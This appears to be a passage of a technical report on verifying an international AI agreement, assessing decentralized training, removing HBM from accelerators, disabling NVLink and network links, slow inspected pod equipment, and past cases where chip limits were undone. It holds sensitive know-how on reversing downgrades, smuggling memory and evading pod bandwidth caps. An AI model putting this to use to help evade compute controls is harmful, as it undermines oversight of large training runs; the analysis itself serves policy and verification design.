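Epoch AI thinks that slow links will not stop developers from training much larger models over the internet. With ordinary methods, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that send 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years. But INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to save bandwidth. Adding two more, 4-bit numbers and sparse updates, could allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, trained with about 64 times as much computing. Covenant-72B, then still in training, has since reached about that size, though with only about eight times INTELLECT-1's computing.

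Epoch AI considers collecting enough chips a bigger obstacle. In December 2025, it estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest ordinary runs. Internet runs were growing about 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, which Epoch AI doubts. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and a network as valuable as Bitcoin's could perform perhaps 3 × 10²⁷. Internet training could therefore keep growing for another three to six years, but it probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

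This is less reassuring for an agreement than it sounds, because a government that wanted to cheat would already own thousands of chips and would not have to recruit volunteers. The draft agreement's threshold is also far below the frontier. At the usual six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, almost half of that threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that oversight has relied on large data centres being easy to detect and belonging to only a few owners. Companies have had little reason to give up these sites, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that developers will enlarge single sites to several gigawatts before they spread a run over many. A ban on large sites would give developers a reason to spread their runs out.

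There are good reasons to doubt that the savings will carry over to frontier models. As the models grew from 150 million weights to 72 billion, the gap between exchanges shrank from 500 steps to 30. Almost all the progress since 2023 has come from compression, and at less than a quarter of a bit per weight, there may be little left to remove. On the other hand, Google's engineers had links of several gigabits per second and no need to try longer gaps. Their results also suggest that the method improves with more training. On text, their 2-billion-weight model was 0.7 points behind ordinary training after 26 billion tokens, but 0.4 points ahead after 1.3 trillion. Newer methods are still reducing traffic. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which groups send small parts of their weights directly to a changing set of other groups. It reports better models,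 with less communication, than the full-copy methods it tested.

The largest saving in these runs grew from 500-fold in November 2023 to 2,200-fold in March 2026. At that rate, developers would need almost ten years to use up the 480-fold margin for pods of 128 chips, but only about four to use up the 13-fold margin for groups like Covenant's. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and a government facing a link limit would probably work harder on the problem than these developers did. If the agreement slowed the links permanently, the negotiators would have to choose a speed low enough to constrain training methods that nobody has invented yet.

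## Removing high-bandwidth memory from finished accelerators

Taking three of the five memory stacks off an H100 would limit the size of the model that a small group of chips can train, and a limit on links between chips is weakest for small groups. The chip has to survive the removal, but there seems to be no public trial of removing stacks from working accelerators, so any estimate of the difficulty has to start from how factories attach them. The construction suggests that removal would be slow and would ruin some of the chips, and that putting the memory back would be even harder.

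### How factories attach the stacks

An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 layers of memory on top of a base die, which passes signals between the memory and the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports more than 1,000 wires between the processor and each stack of HBM3E, a recent generation. The interposer is needed because there are so many wires.

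Thousands of solder joints called micro-bumps, roughly a twentieth of a millimetre apart, connect the stack to the interposer. The factory fills the gaps between them with underfill, a resin that hardens and protects the joints when the parts expand and contract with heat. A moulding compound usually surrounds the processor and the stacks, joining them into one solid block. Depending on the product, a metal lid then covers the block, or a metal frame stiffens its edges and leaves the silicon exposed to the cooler.

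Memory on a graphics card is much easier to replace than HBM. Each GDDR chip has its own package, which is attached to the circuit board by fewer than 200 solder balls about three-quarters of a millimetre apart. Ordinary repair shops can unsolder parts like these, and some fit higher-capacity memory chips to graphics cards. An HBM stack has many more joints, spaced more than ten times as closely, and hardened resin holds them in place.

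The stack is also fragile. Patel and colleagues explain that manufacturers thin the memory dies to keep the stack within about 0.72 millimetres, and that thinner dies warp and break more easily. Memory is also sensitive to heat, so heating one stack to loosen it could damage neighbouring stacks that are meant to stay.

### Positions that manufacturers leave unused

An accelerator can work with less memory than its design allows. The H100, for example, has five memory stacks and a dummy in place of a sixth. NVIDIA's A30 has the same die design as the A100, which has five stacks, but its 3,072-bit memory interface is enough for only three. Manufacturers also disable small amounts of installed memory. The H200 has six 24-gigabyte stacks, or 144 gigabytes in all, but NVIDIA sells it as a 141-gigabyte chip.

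According to Epoch AI, the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerator have the same computing die but different memory. One has 144 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, and the other has 128 gigabytes of a cheaper kind of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second.

These products show that a die can work with fewer stacks or slower memory, but their makers chose the memory before assembly. The H100's dummy stack also helps keep the block flat and strong. The chip's fuses or firmware have to record which stacks are present, because the chip tests its memory when it starts up. If a stack were removed after assembly, the accelerator might not start until someone with the manufacturer's tools and signing keys changed that record. So even physical removal would probably need the manufacturer's help.

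### Three ways to take memory away

Technicians could remove a memory stack, limit the memory in firmware, or permanently disable the interface that connects the stack to the processor, either with fuses or by physically destroying the connection. Nobody has published failure rates or working times for any of these methods on AI accelerators, so the table gives rough judgements based on how the packages are built.

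| Method | Risk of killing the chip | Equipment | Speed across thousands of chips | What reversal would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the stack | High | Precision packaging tools | Perhaps an hour or more per stack | Matching HBM and a packaging plant that can repair the interposer |
| Destroy the stack or its interface in place | Moderate | Electrical tools that someone would have to develop | Perhaps minutes per chip | A new stack if only the memory is dead, or a new processor if the interface is |
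| Disable the interface with fuses | Low, if the chip has suitable fuses | The manufacturer's programming tools | Minutes per chip | Altering the fuses or how the chip reads them |
| Limit the memory in firmware | Very low | A network connection | Thousands of chips in a day | Different firmware, or a flaw in the signature check |

The risk of physical removal adds up with each stack. Memory makers have the same problem when they build the stacks. In an example from Patel and colleagues, each layer bonds successfully 99 percent of the time, so an eight-layer stack succeeds only 92 percent of the time. If an accelerator survived each removal with 95 percent probability, its chance of surviving three would be:

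0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86 percent

For 100,000 H100s at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that would mean losing around 14,000 chips worth almost $450 million. With a 99 percent chance of success per stack, the loss would be about 3,000 chips. Either loss might be acceptable to an owner who would otherwise have to destroy all the chips, but probably not to one who could keep them intact under monitoring.

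Removal would also be slow. Suppose each stack took an hour, including taking the accelerator off its board and testing it afterwards. A hundred workstations running around the clock would need about four months to remove three stacks from each of 100,000 chips. A thousand workstations would need more than five years to do the same for the 15.7 million chips whose owners Epoch AI can identify. Newer chips would take longer, since each of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators has eight stacks.

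Reversing the removal would be at least as slow. The owner would need memory stacks of the right generation and would have to clean old solder and resin off the interposer without breaking its wiring. Each new stack would then have to line up with thousands of contacts to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Factories align stacks this precisely every day, but with clean new parts.

Some indirect evidence suggests that even manufacturers find this repair difficult. Faulty HBM is the leading cause of accelerator failures, according to Patel and colleagues. The owner of a $31,000 chip with one bad stack would gladly pay to replace it, yet nobody seems to have documented a routine replacement service. Epoch AI also notes that assembly failures cost more as packages get larger, because each failed package contains more valuable parts. Those failures would be much cheaper if factories could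 easily swap one bad stack. But this evidence is fairly weak, because companies that can buy new accelerators have much less reason to develop the repair than a government whose chips had all lost their memory.

Disabling the memory interface with fuses avoids the risk of damaging the package. Each stack connects to its own circuits near the edge of the processor die, and fuses could disable those circuits just as they disable computing blocks. But the memory stays in place, so anyone who got around the fuses would have the full chip back without buying HBM.

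Destroying the interface circuits in place would be much harder to reverse, because they are part of the processor die and nobody could replace them separately. Destroying only the memory would be easier to reverse, though the owner would still have to remove the dead stack and attach a new one. Either method might be faster than removing the stack. But parts of a package share power supplies, so the damage could spread, and someone would have to design and test a method for each type of accelerator.

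A firmware limit is by far the easiest to apply, because it could be sent out as an update without anyone opening a server. NVIDIA's data-centre chips can already divide their memory among several users and run it below full speed. Like any firmware cap, though, a new limit suits only chips that stay under monitoring.

Of the four options, in-place destruction seems the most worth testing for chips that would leave monitoring, because the loss is permanent and the chips need less handling. A first trial would be fairly cheap. If a chipmaker tried it on 300 ageing A100s and all of them still worked afterward, the true failure rate would probably be below 1 percent. But the trial would have to run for months, because a weakened joint may fail only after the chip has heated and cooled many times.

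### The reported recovery of HBM2E in China

The best-known report of people removing HBM from finished packages describes a way around American export controls. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of loose HBM stacks to China, but chips that already contained HBM were still legal to sell if their computing performance was below the limits.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported the following April that several companies were using this gap. By their account, CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in the region, supplied HBM2E, an older generation, to the chip design company Faraday. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL mount the memory beside a cheap processor die, then shipped the packages to China, where buyers unsoldered the memory. Patel and colleagues thought the packages used very weak solder with a low melting point so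 that the memory stacks would come off easily.

Their evidence included a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue soon after the controls took effect. The rise is consistent with their account, but a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons, and they explicitly present the detail about the solder as their opinion.

SemiAnalysis still described the trade as active in August 2025. A month later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, wrote that they believed it had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal. They credited their own warnings, which they had given privately in January and then published, and added that HBM might still be reaching China in other ways. (The September article also describes the controls as starting above HBM2E, which would have left nothing to disguise. The August report says they cover all loose stacks.)

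Later coverage adds little independent confirmation. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) repeats the account and relies on SemiAnalysis for the judgement that the trade has ended. It quotes no reply from the companies, and asks the American government to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean firms knowingly broke the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and found an older type of HBM. This older HBM could have come from recovered stacks or from the millions of stacks that Chinese companies bought before the controls took effect.

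Even if the account is entirely accurate, it provides little evidence about removing memory from an H100. The packages were reportedly designed to be taken apart, whereas the joints in an ordinary accelerator have to survive years of heating and cooling. The buyers also wanted only the memory, so they could ruin the processor die, which was cheap and had no other purpose. A downgrade has to leave the processor working but can destroy the memory stack.

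The report is more useful as evidence of demand. If it is accurate, several companies found it worthwhile to package memory, ship it and then remove it from the packages, just to get HBM2E past a border. The parties to an agreement that produced loose stacks would have to expect similar efforts to obtain them.

### What removed stacks would be worth

HBM is now much scarcer than it was then. SK Hynix, the largest producer, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company's output of HBM and ordinary memory is practically booked until 2029, according to Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle*. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply and reports that Samsung has already allocated all its 2027 production of HBM4, the newest generation.

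Manufacturers are moving production from ordinary memory to HBM, but that takes time. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive who expects HBM to rise from 20 percent of all DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30 percent in 2027. DRAM includes HBM and most other computer memory.

The shortage may not last under an agreement. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of possible overcapacity once manufacturers have expanded. A treaty that stopped most production of AI chips would also cut demand for HBM. Loose stacks might then be cheap and plentiful for anyone who could still buy them legally, but a party trying to build chips in secret would still want untracked stacks.

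The value of a removed stack also depends on whether any chip can use it. The server version of the H100 uses HBM3. NVIDIA's newest accelerators use HBM4, which has twice as many data connections per stack, so they couldn't use stacks taken from H100s. Epoch AI describes a similar problem at Huawei, whose stock of Samsung HBM2E doesn't suit the Ascend 950 but can still go into the older 910C.

That makes the A100 a more worrying source than the H100. An 80-gigabyte A100 has five 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, and Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks for its 128 gigabytes. Removing three stacks from each of a million A100s would yield 3 million. If they all survived and worked in the 910C, they would be enough for 375,000 accelerators, equal to a quarter of the 1.5 million Ascend accelerators of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Many stacks would probably break or suffer heat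 damage, but a buyer with no other source of HBM might accept a high failure rate.

New HBM2E is also getting harder to find. Samsung had reportedly begun taking final orders for it by April 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Phasing Out HBM2E as Focus Shifts to HBM3E and HBM4* (2025). This makes removal harder to reverse, because an owner restoring A100s several years into an agreement might find that no major manufacturer still made HBM2E and that the best supply was the stacks technicians had removed from those same chips. H100s would be somewhat easier to restore. The H200 combines the same die design with HBM3E, so HBM3E might work in an H100 too. But SK Hynix expects its HBM4 output to overtake its HBM3E output in the last quarter of 2026.

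An ordinary company would have no commercial reason to risk a working H100 for its memory. AI Frontiers estimates that 7 million Samsung stacks bought in 2024 were worth over $1 billion, or at least $140 each. Even at several times that price, three stacks would be worth far less than the H100. Salvage could make more sense for old or broken accelerators, because the memory may be the most valuable part left.

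### China's supply of HBM

China has the strongest reason to salvage stacks, because HBM limits how many accelerators it can make. Its companies collected about 13 million foreign stacks before and shortly after the 2024 controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung sent 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Huawei used much of this stock in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

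Domestic production is growing from a low base. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, describes the leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, as producing HBM2, more than two generations behind its foreign competitors. CXMT was preparing to make HBM3, but some experts doubted that more than 40 percent of its stacks would work before the second half of 2026. Forecasts for that year vary widely:

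| Forecast | Chinese HBM production in 2026 | Accelerators it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million stacks, from CXMT alone | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | About 7 million stacks | About 600,000, after losses in packaging |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Not given in stacks | About 240,000 Ascend 950s with 96 gigabytes each |

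On any of these figures, a few million salvaged stacks would be a large addition, but they wouldn't bring China level with NVIDIA. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA. By then, the performance of each chip would increasingly limit Huawei too. But much smaller amounts of computing would matter under an agreement with low limits.

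Chinese HBM could eventually make reversal easier too. If CXMT's HBM3 met the usual standard, it might in principle fit an H100. The owner would still need someone to attach it, and China is building closely related skills. Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* reports that Tongfu Microelectronics, one of the world's largest chip-packaging companies, has sent customers samples of HBM2 stacks it assembled from other firms' dies. Bonding dies into a new stack is easier than repairing a damaged interposer, but the two jobs use some of the same equipment and knowledge.

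### Counting or destroying the stacks

If governments announced a year in advance that accelerators would lose memory, a party planning to cheat could stockpile spare stacks in the meantime, as buyers did in December 2024. Thirteen million stacks of the right generation would be enough to replace three in each of more than 4 million accelerators. Negotiators would therefore need to account for existing stocks of HBM as well as the stacks removed from accelerators.

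American export rules include a simple way to count memory stacks. Under one licence exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets companies send loose stacks abroad for packaging. When the finished chips come back, the exporter must confirm that they contain as many stacks as it sent out, and keep a record for BIS to inspect. An agreement could similarly compare the number of stacks missing from altered accelerators with the number that arrived at a guarded store or a shredder.

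Destroying the removed stacks would be safer than storing them, since working stacks could be used to reverse the downgrade. It would also be consistent with the ban on unauthorised salvage in MIRI's draft. Destruction would waste scarce memory that could have gone into permitted products, but used stacks of an old generation would have few legal buyers. If technicians don't have to save the stacks, they can also choose a removal method that protects the processor even if it damages the memory, which might improve the accelerator's chance of survival.

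## Disabling fast links between chips in installed racks

Most of the wiring between accelerators runs outside the package, where technicians can reach it with ordinary tools. This makes fast links much easier to remove than HBM, but most ways of cutting them are also easier to reverse. Cutting NVLink alone isn't enough, because each chip still has a network connection fast enough for large training runs.

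### Boards of eight chips and racks of 72

The server version of the H100 usually comes on an HGX board, which holds eight accelerators and the NVSwitch chips that connect them. According to NVIDIA (2019), a manual that the company has since extended to newer boards, each H100 has 18 NVLinks, with four going to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. The newer B200 board has only two switches, and each accelerator has nine links to each. The factory solders the switches to the board, but each accelerator is a separate module in a socket. The server maker Dell tells technicians to remove an H100 by undoing four corner screws and lifting it off.

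The NVL72 rack extends NVLink to 72 accelerators. The DGX GB200 version has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each and nine switch trays with two NVSwitch chips each (NVIDIA, 2025). The trays plug into cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack, often called the spine. The 72 accelerators have 18 links each and the 18 switch chips have 72 ports each. Both total 1,296, so the rack has no spare port for an NVLink cable to a neighbouring rack.

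| | HGX H100 | HGX B200 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators joined by NVLink | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| NVSwitch chips | 4, soldered to the board | 2, soldered to the board | 18, in nine removable trays |
| NVLinks per accelerator | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| NVLink speed per accelerator, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

An agreement would need separate instructions for each design, because companies link their chips differently. In Google's TPU v4 machines, each chip connects to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Copper cables join the 64 chips in a rack, and optical fibres connect the racks through optical switches. Unplugging the fibres would leave separate groups of 64 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses thousands of optical transceivers to join 384 accelerators across 16 racks, and removing the transceivers would leave servers of eight accelerators each.

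### Six places to cut

The times in this table assume that two trained people do the work and have all the parts they need. They are rough estimates based on the number of steps in the manufacturers' instructions, not on trials.

| Where the cut is | What still works | What restores the links | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or firmware settings | All the chips, alone or in small groups | Different settings | Seconds to minutes |
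| NVL72 switch trays | All 72 chips, over the network cards | The same trays or spares | Half a day to a day per rack |
| NVL72 cable spine | All 72 chips, over the network cards | New cable cartridges | One to three days per rack |
| Connectors on a tray or module | The chips, if the contacts for power and PCI Express survive | New connectors, or a new board or module | Several days in a workshop |
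| Switches or wiring on an HGX board | All eight chips, if the software allows it | A new board | Half a day to a day per server |
| Link circuits on the accelerator's die | The chip, over PCI Express and the network | Another accelerator, or a way around the fuses | About an hour to swap a module, unknown for fuses |

Changing settings is the quickest way to disable the links. A program called Fabric Manager configures the switches on an HGX board, and by default a user assigned a single accelerator gets no NVLinks. An example log in DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* shows the program reporting that every switch was configured four seconds after it started. On an NVL72, administrators can divide the accelerators into isolated groups by typing commands on a switch, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. Such settings could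 split a rack into small pods without anyone touching the hardware, but the same administrators could undo them just as easily.

Removing the NVL72's switch trays disables its fast links without damaging the accelerators. In Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray*, a technician powers off the tray, slides it out and connects equipment for handling its coolant. The job also requires a mechanical lift, and Lenovo restricts it to technicians it has certified. Because each accelerator has one link to every switch, removing one of the nine trays should reduce every accelerator's NVLink bandwidth by a ninth. In theory, negotiators could set the speed by choosing how many trays to leave in. With one tray left, each accelerator would have 200 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions.

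The cable spine takes more work to replace because it is behind everything else. According to Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack*, the technician first removes all the compute and switch trays, disconnects the power and loosens 54 screws. Cutting the cables would be much quicker than replacing them. But the cartridges contain only cable and connectors, so a country with an electronics industry might learn to make its own.

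On an HGX board, someone could destroy the switches or drill through the wiring between them and the accelerators. Repairing the wiring looks impractical, since each H100 link carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction and a hand-soldered jumper would probably distort such fast signals. The owner would be more likely to replace the board. Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU baseboard* describes taking the server out of its rack, removing the fans, processors and cooling plates, and undoing 17 screws. Two people then lift out the board, and the accelerators unscrew from it one by one. NVIDIA (2025) recommends a stress test of about 20 minutes after servicing its DGX version.

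Damaging the switches might also disable more than the links. According to NVIDIA's manual, its Fabric Manager software can respond to a failed switch by stopping, which prevents any AI program from starting on the server. It can instead turn off the faulty switch and continue at five-sixths of the bandwidth, but only on A100 boards and only after a single failure. H100 chips can run without NVLink, as they do when an owner uses NVIDIA's partitioning feature to divide one among several users. But a board with four failed switches would probably need new settings or software from NVIDIA before its chips were useful again.

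Ruining the connectors would be more delicate. An H100 module also gets its power and its PCI Express connection through its socket, so a technician would have to damage some contacts and leave the rest intact. Replacing a connector has to be done in a workshop, but it is much easier than attaching a new HBM stack.

The link circuits on the die are the hardest part to restore if fuses disable them permanently. NVIDIA already sells H100s with inactive links. According to Dell's *PowerEdge*, the H100 NVL, a plug-in card, uses 12 of its 18 links and keeps the other six on standby in case of a fault. This shows that the chip works with fewer links, but standby links can be switched back on, so they are not a downgrade. As with computing blocks, inspectors would have to determine whether a fuse or a setting had disabled the links, and installed chips may have no unused fuses.

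### Who has the spare parts

With enough spares, restoring the links would be fairly quick. For 100,000 accelerators in NVL72 racks, a hundred two-person teams could put the switch trays back in one to two weeks. Replacing the boards under 100,000 H100s would take the same teams two to four months, because they would have to open 12,500 servers instead of 1,389 racks. A government could train more teams, so the supply of parts matters more than labour.

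NVIDIA has some control over that supply. In its service manual for the DGX H100, it tells owners to use only replacements that NVIDIA provides, and its list of parts customers can replace includes network cards but not the accelerator board or its switches. The contents page of its service manual for the DGX GB200 lists chapters on power supplies and cache drives, but none on switch trays or cable cartridges. A party planning to leave an agreement could still stockpile these parts or take them from broken machines.

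MIRI's draft defines covered clusters by their AI chips, so a warehouse of spare switch trays would probably fall outside the definition. An agreement that relied on removing trays would need to count them too. Removing them from racks holding 100,000 accelerators in total would produce 12,500 trays to destroy or guard. Cuts on the die avoid this problem because the replacement part is an intact accelerator, which the agreement already limits.

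### The path through the network cards

Without NVLink, the chips can still communicate over PCI Express and the server's 400-gigabit network cards, one per accelerator. For an eight-chip H200 board, NVIDIA lists 7.2 terabytes per second of total NVLink bandwidth and 0.8 terabytes per second of network bandwidth, so the network has a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth. An NVL72 accelerator also has one 400-gigabit card, which is as fast as one of its 18 NVLinks.

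That is enough for a lot of training. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s with reduced NVLink, gives a rough idea of how much disabling the links would slow training. Without NVLink to distribute each token's data within a server, a chip might have to send the data over the network to as many as eight other chips instead of four servers, doubling the network traffic. Communication already took about as long as the computation it overlapped with, so the training might have taken about twice as long. The same 2,048 chips would then pass the draft agreement's threshold for banned training in about a month instead of 15 days. This estimate ignores delays inside the servers and any new tricks the engineers might find.

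A useful cap would therefore have to cover the network cards too, along with every other way out of the machine. One compute tray in NVIDIA's rack has:

- four 400-gigabit ports for the network that connects racks
- four more fast ports on two BlueField cards, which handle storage and management
- four 1-gigabit sockets, one of which NVIDIA's layout leaves unconnected

That makes 216 sockets on the compute trays of one rack. Even a 1-gigabit socket is a thousand times faster than the 1-megabit limit Scher and Thiergart suggest for a pod. Unplugging the cables or removing the cards would be easy, but network cards are ordinary commercial parts that a technician can replace in minutes.

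PCI Express is harder to remove because an accelerator receives its programs and data through it. The connection has 16 lanes, and a downgrade could disable 15 of them. On an H100, the remaining lane would still carry about 4 gigabytes (32 gigabits) per second in each direction. Slowing it to the pod limit would make the chip nearly useless, since loading 80 gigabytes of weights would take more than a week. A permanent limit on the chip must therefore be far less strict than a limit around a pod, where the connection can run at high speed while a model loads and then be slowed.

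### What permitted services would lose

A model that fits on one chip would lose almost nothing if NVLink disappeared. A dense model spread over two chips would also manage fairly well. Suppose two H100s run Meta's Llama 3 70B and divide every matrix between them. They have to combine their results twice in each of the model's 80 layers, and each result is a list of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each:

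80 × 2 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 2.6 MB per token

PCI Express carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it could transfer the data the chips exchange for each token in 0.04 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. Each exchange would also add a short delay. Reading a 10,000-token prompt would be noticeably slower, because the exchanges would take 0.4 seconds instead of 0.06, on top of about 0.7 seconds of computing.

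Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, depend much more on fast links because of the traffic between their experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum for DeepSeek-V3 of about 1,200 tokens per second for each user at the NVLink speed of an NVL72, and about 67 at the speed of the network cards.

A chat service could continue, because 67 tokens per second is faster than a user can read. The slowdown would matter more for programs that write long chains of reasoning or run many steps without a person. Operators could also reduce the traffic by putting more experts on each chip, but this would leave less memory for users' conversations. DeepSeek has served its model from H800s over an ordinary data-centre network, so losing the fast links would probably only make serving slower and more expensive.

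Disabling NVLink but leaving the network cards working is therefore a poor choice for an agreement. It slows the best current services, but a developer can still use the cards to connect thousands of chips for a training run.

### Slow equipment around intact chips

Scher and Thiergart would instead leave the fast links inside each pod and put slow, inspected network equipment around it. This suits NVIDIA's layouts fairly well, because NVLink already stops at the edge of the HGX board or the NVL72 rack. An NVL72 would make a pod of 72 chips, which could serve a large sparse model at full speed. Several HGX servers could also share a pod and connect to each other within it over the ordinary network.

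Normal network cables would be too fast, since standard Ethernet usually carries at least a gigabit per second. The equipment would therefore have to be specially made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes monitoring its supply chain, because someone could supply a "slow" cable that secretly runs fast. Inspectors would not need to see the model's weights, code or data, which would make inspections easier for companies and governments to accept. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes, but they base this on analysis, not a trial.

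Making sure that nothing else connects the pods would be harder. A single optical fibre, thin enough to hide among the coolant hoses, could carry 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors would have to block or account for all 216 sockets on an NVL72's compute trays, plus those on its switch trays. Scher and Thiergart propose a metal enclosure to block hidden radios, but it would need openings for coolant and for cables carrying about 120 kilowatts of power. Each opening could leak a signal, and the power cables could carry data unless the enclosure filtered them.

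People could also carry data out by hand. Each compute tray in NVIDIA's rack has four 3.84-terabyte drives, and one of them could hold all 812 gigabytes of corrections for Llama 3.1 405B. If someone carried a drive out of a pod once an hour, the average speed would be:

812 GB ÷ 3,600 seconds = 226 MB/s

That is 1.8 gigabits per second, or 1,800 times the pod limit. A pod of 128 H100s would need about an hour for 500 training steps, the longest gap between exchanges that has worked in DiLoCo experiments, and that was only with a small model. The cameras would need to cover the drive bays as well as the cables, and the rules might have to require sealed drives.

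This equipment is adjustable, so while an agreement lasts, the parties could loosen the limit for a service that handles images, shrink the pods if training methods improved, or allow a large training run once they considered it safe. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a government could break such a limit very easily after a change of policy. Its technicians would only need to replace the slow equipment with normal cables and switches, which might take hours for a few pods and days for a large site. The accelerators would be intact, with all their memory and fast links.

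## Recorded cases of limits being undone

A downgrade inside a chip may have to withstand its owner's attempts to undo it for years. Manufacturers have sold many chips with limits meant to last, and buyers have removed a good number of those limits. There seems to be no public case of anyone restoring a limited H100, so the evidence comes from graphics cards, mining cards and Chinese repair shops. A way around a software limit usually worked on a whole range of cards, at almost no cost per card. Fuses have a better record, but in 2026 they failed on a card that uses the A100's processor die.

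### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that NVIDIA had intended for games. Miners earn money by computing hashes, so they judge a card by its hash rate, the number of hashes it computes per second. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver software for NVIDIA's new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half, while games would still run at full speed. An agreement to slow AI training but not inference would need a similarly selective limit.

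NVIDIA told journalists that the GeForce RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake. The limiter lasted about three weeks, until NVIDIA accidentally gave developers a test driver without the complete throttling code in mid-March, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Notebookcheck put the card's mining speed at 25 MH/s with the limiter and 45 to 50 MH/s with the new driver. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people could still download it elsewhere.

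NVIDIA restored the limiter in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, and extended it to three more models from late May. NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said the limit would apply only to newly made cards, which would carry a label. As with its chips for China, NVIDIA never had to limit hardware already in use.

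The second version of Nvidia's mining limit lasted longer, but NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, gradually undid most of it with a program that miners only had to install. In August 2021, NiceHash announced a way to reach 70 percent of full speed. In May 2022, it announced a full unlock for every limited card except two newer models, and the Polish testing site Benchmark.pl confirmed that it worked, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that the software could reach 90 percent on those two models.

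By then, undoing the limit was becoming less valuable. Graphics card prices had been falling since the start of the year, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022), and Ethereum stopped using miners that September. The second version had kept cards below full speed for about eleven of the sixteen months in which it mattered. A limit that eventually fails can still be worth having if what it delays loses its value in the meantime. An agreement on AI couldn't count on that, because a restored accelerator would probably still be useful for training years later.

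### A mining card with the A100's die

NVIDIA also sold miners a separate line of cards. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, is nearly a downgraded A100, with the same processor die and far more HBM than its owner could use. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, the card went on sale in 2021 with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory, 70 working blocks instead of the A100's 108, and a slow PCI Express connection.

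NVIDIA also throttled the multiply-and-add instruction on which most AI software depends. The hardware review *All GB/s without FLOPS* called the card impractical for ready-made software, although its memory bandwidth was still high. Programmers could rewrite their code to avoid the slow instruction. This left the limits in place but allowed 6.25 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about half of what the card later proved capable of. Xing (2025) tested a workaround of this kind for AI programs in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*.

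The limits began to fail in June 2026, when Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a paper on a flaw in the card's security processor. By July, unlocked cards were available to rent. One user of NVIDIA's developer forum rented eight and posted the results in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Each card had 64 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. In 16-bit tests, each ran at 163 to 171 trillion operations per second, a little over half of the A100's theoretical peak. The 32-bit instruction that had been throttled ran about 32 times as fast as before.

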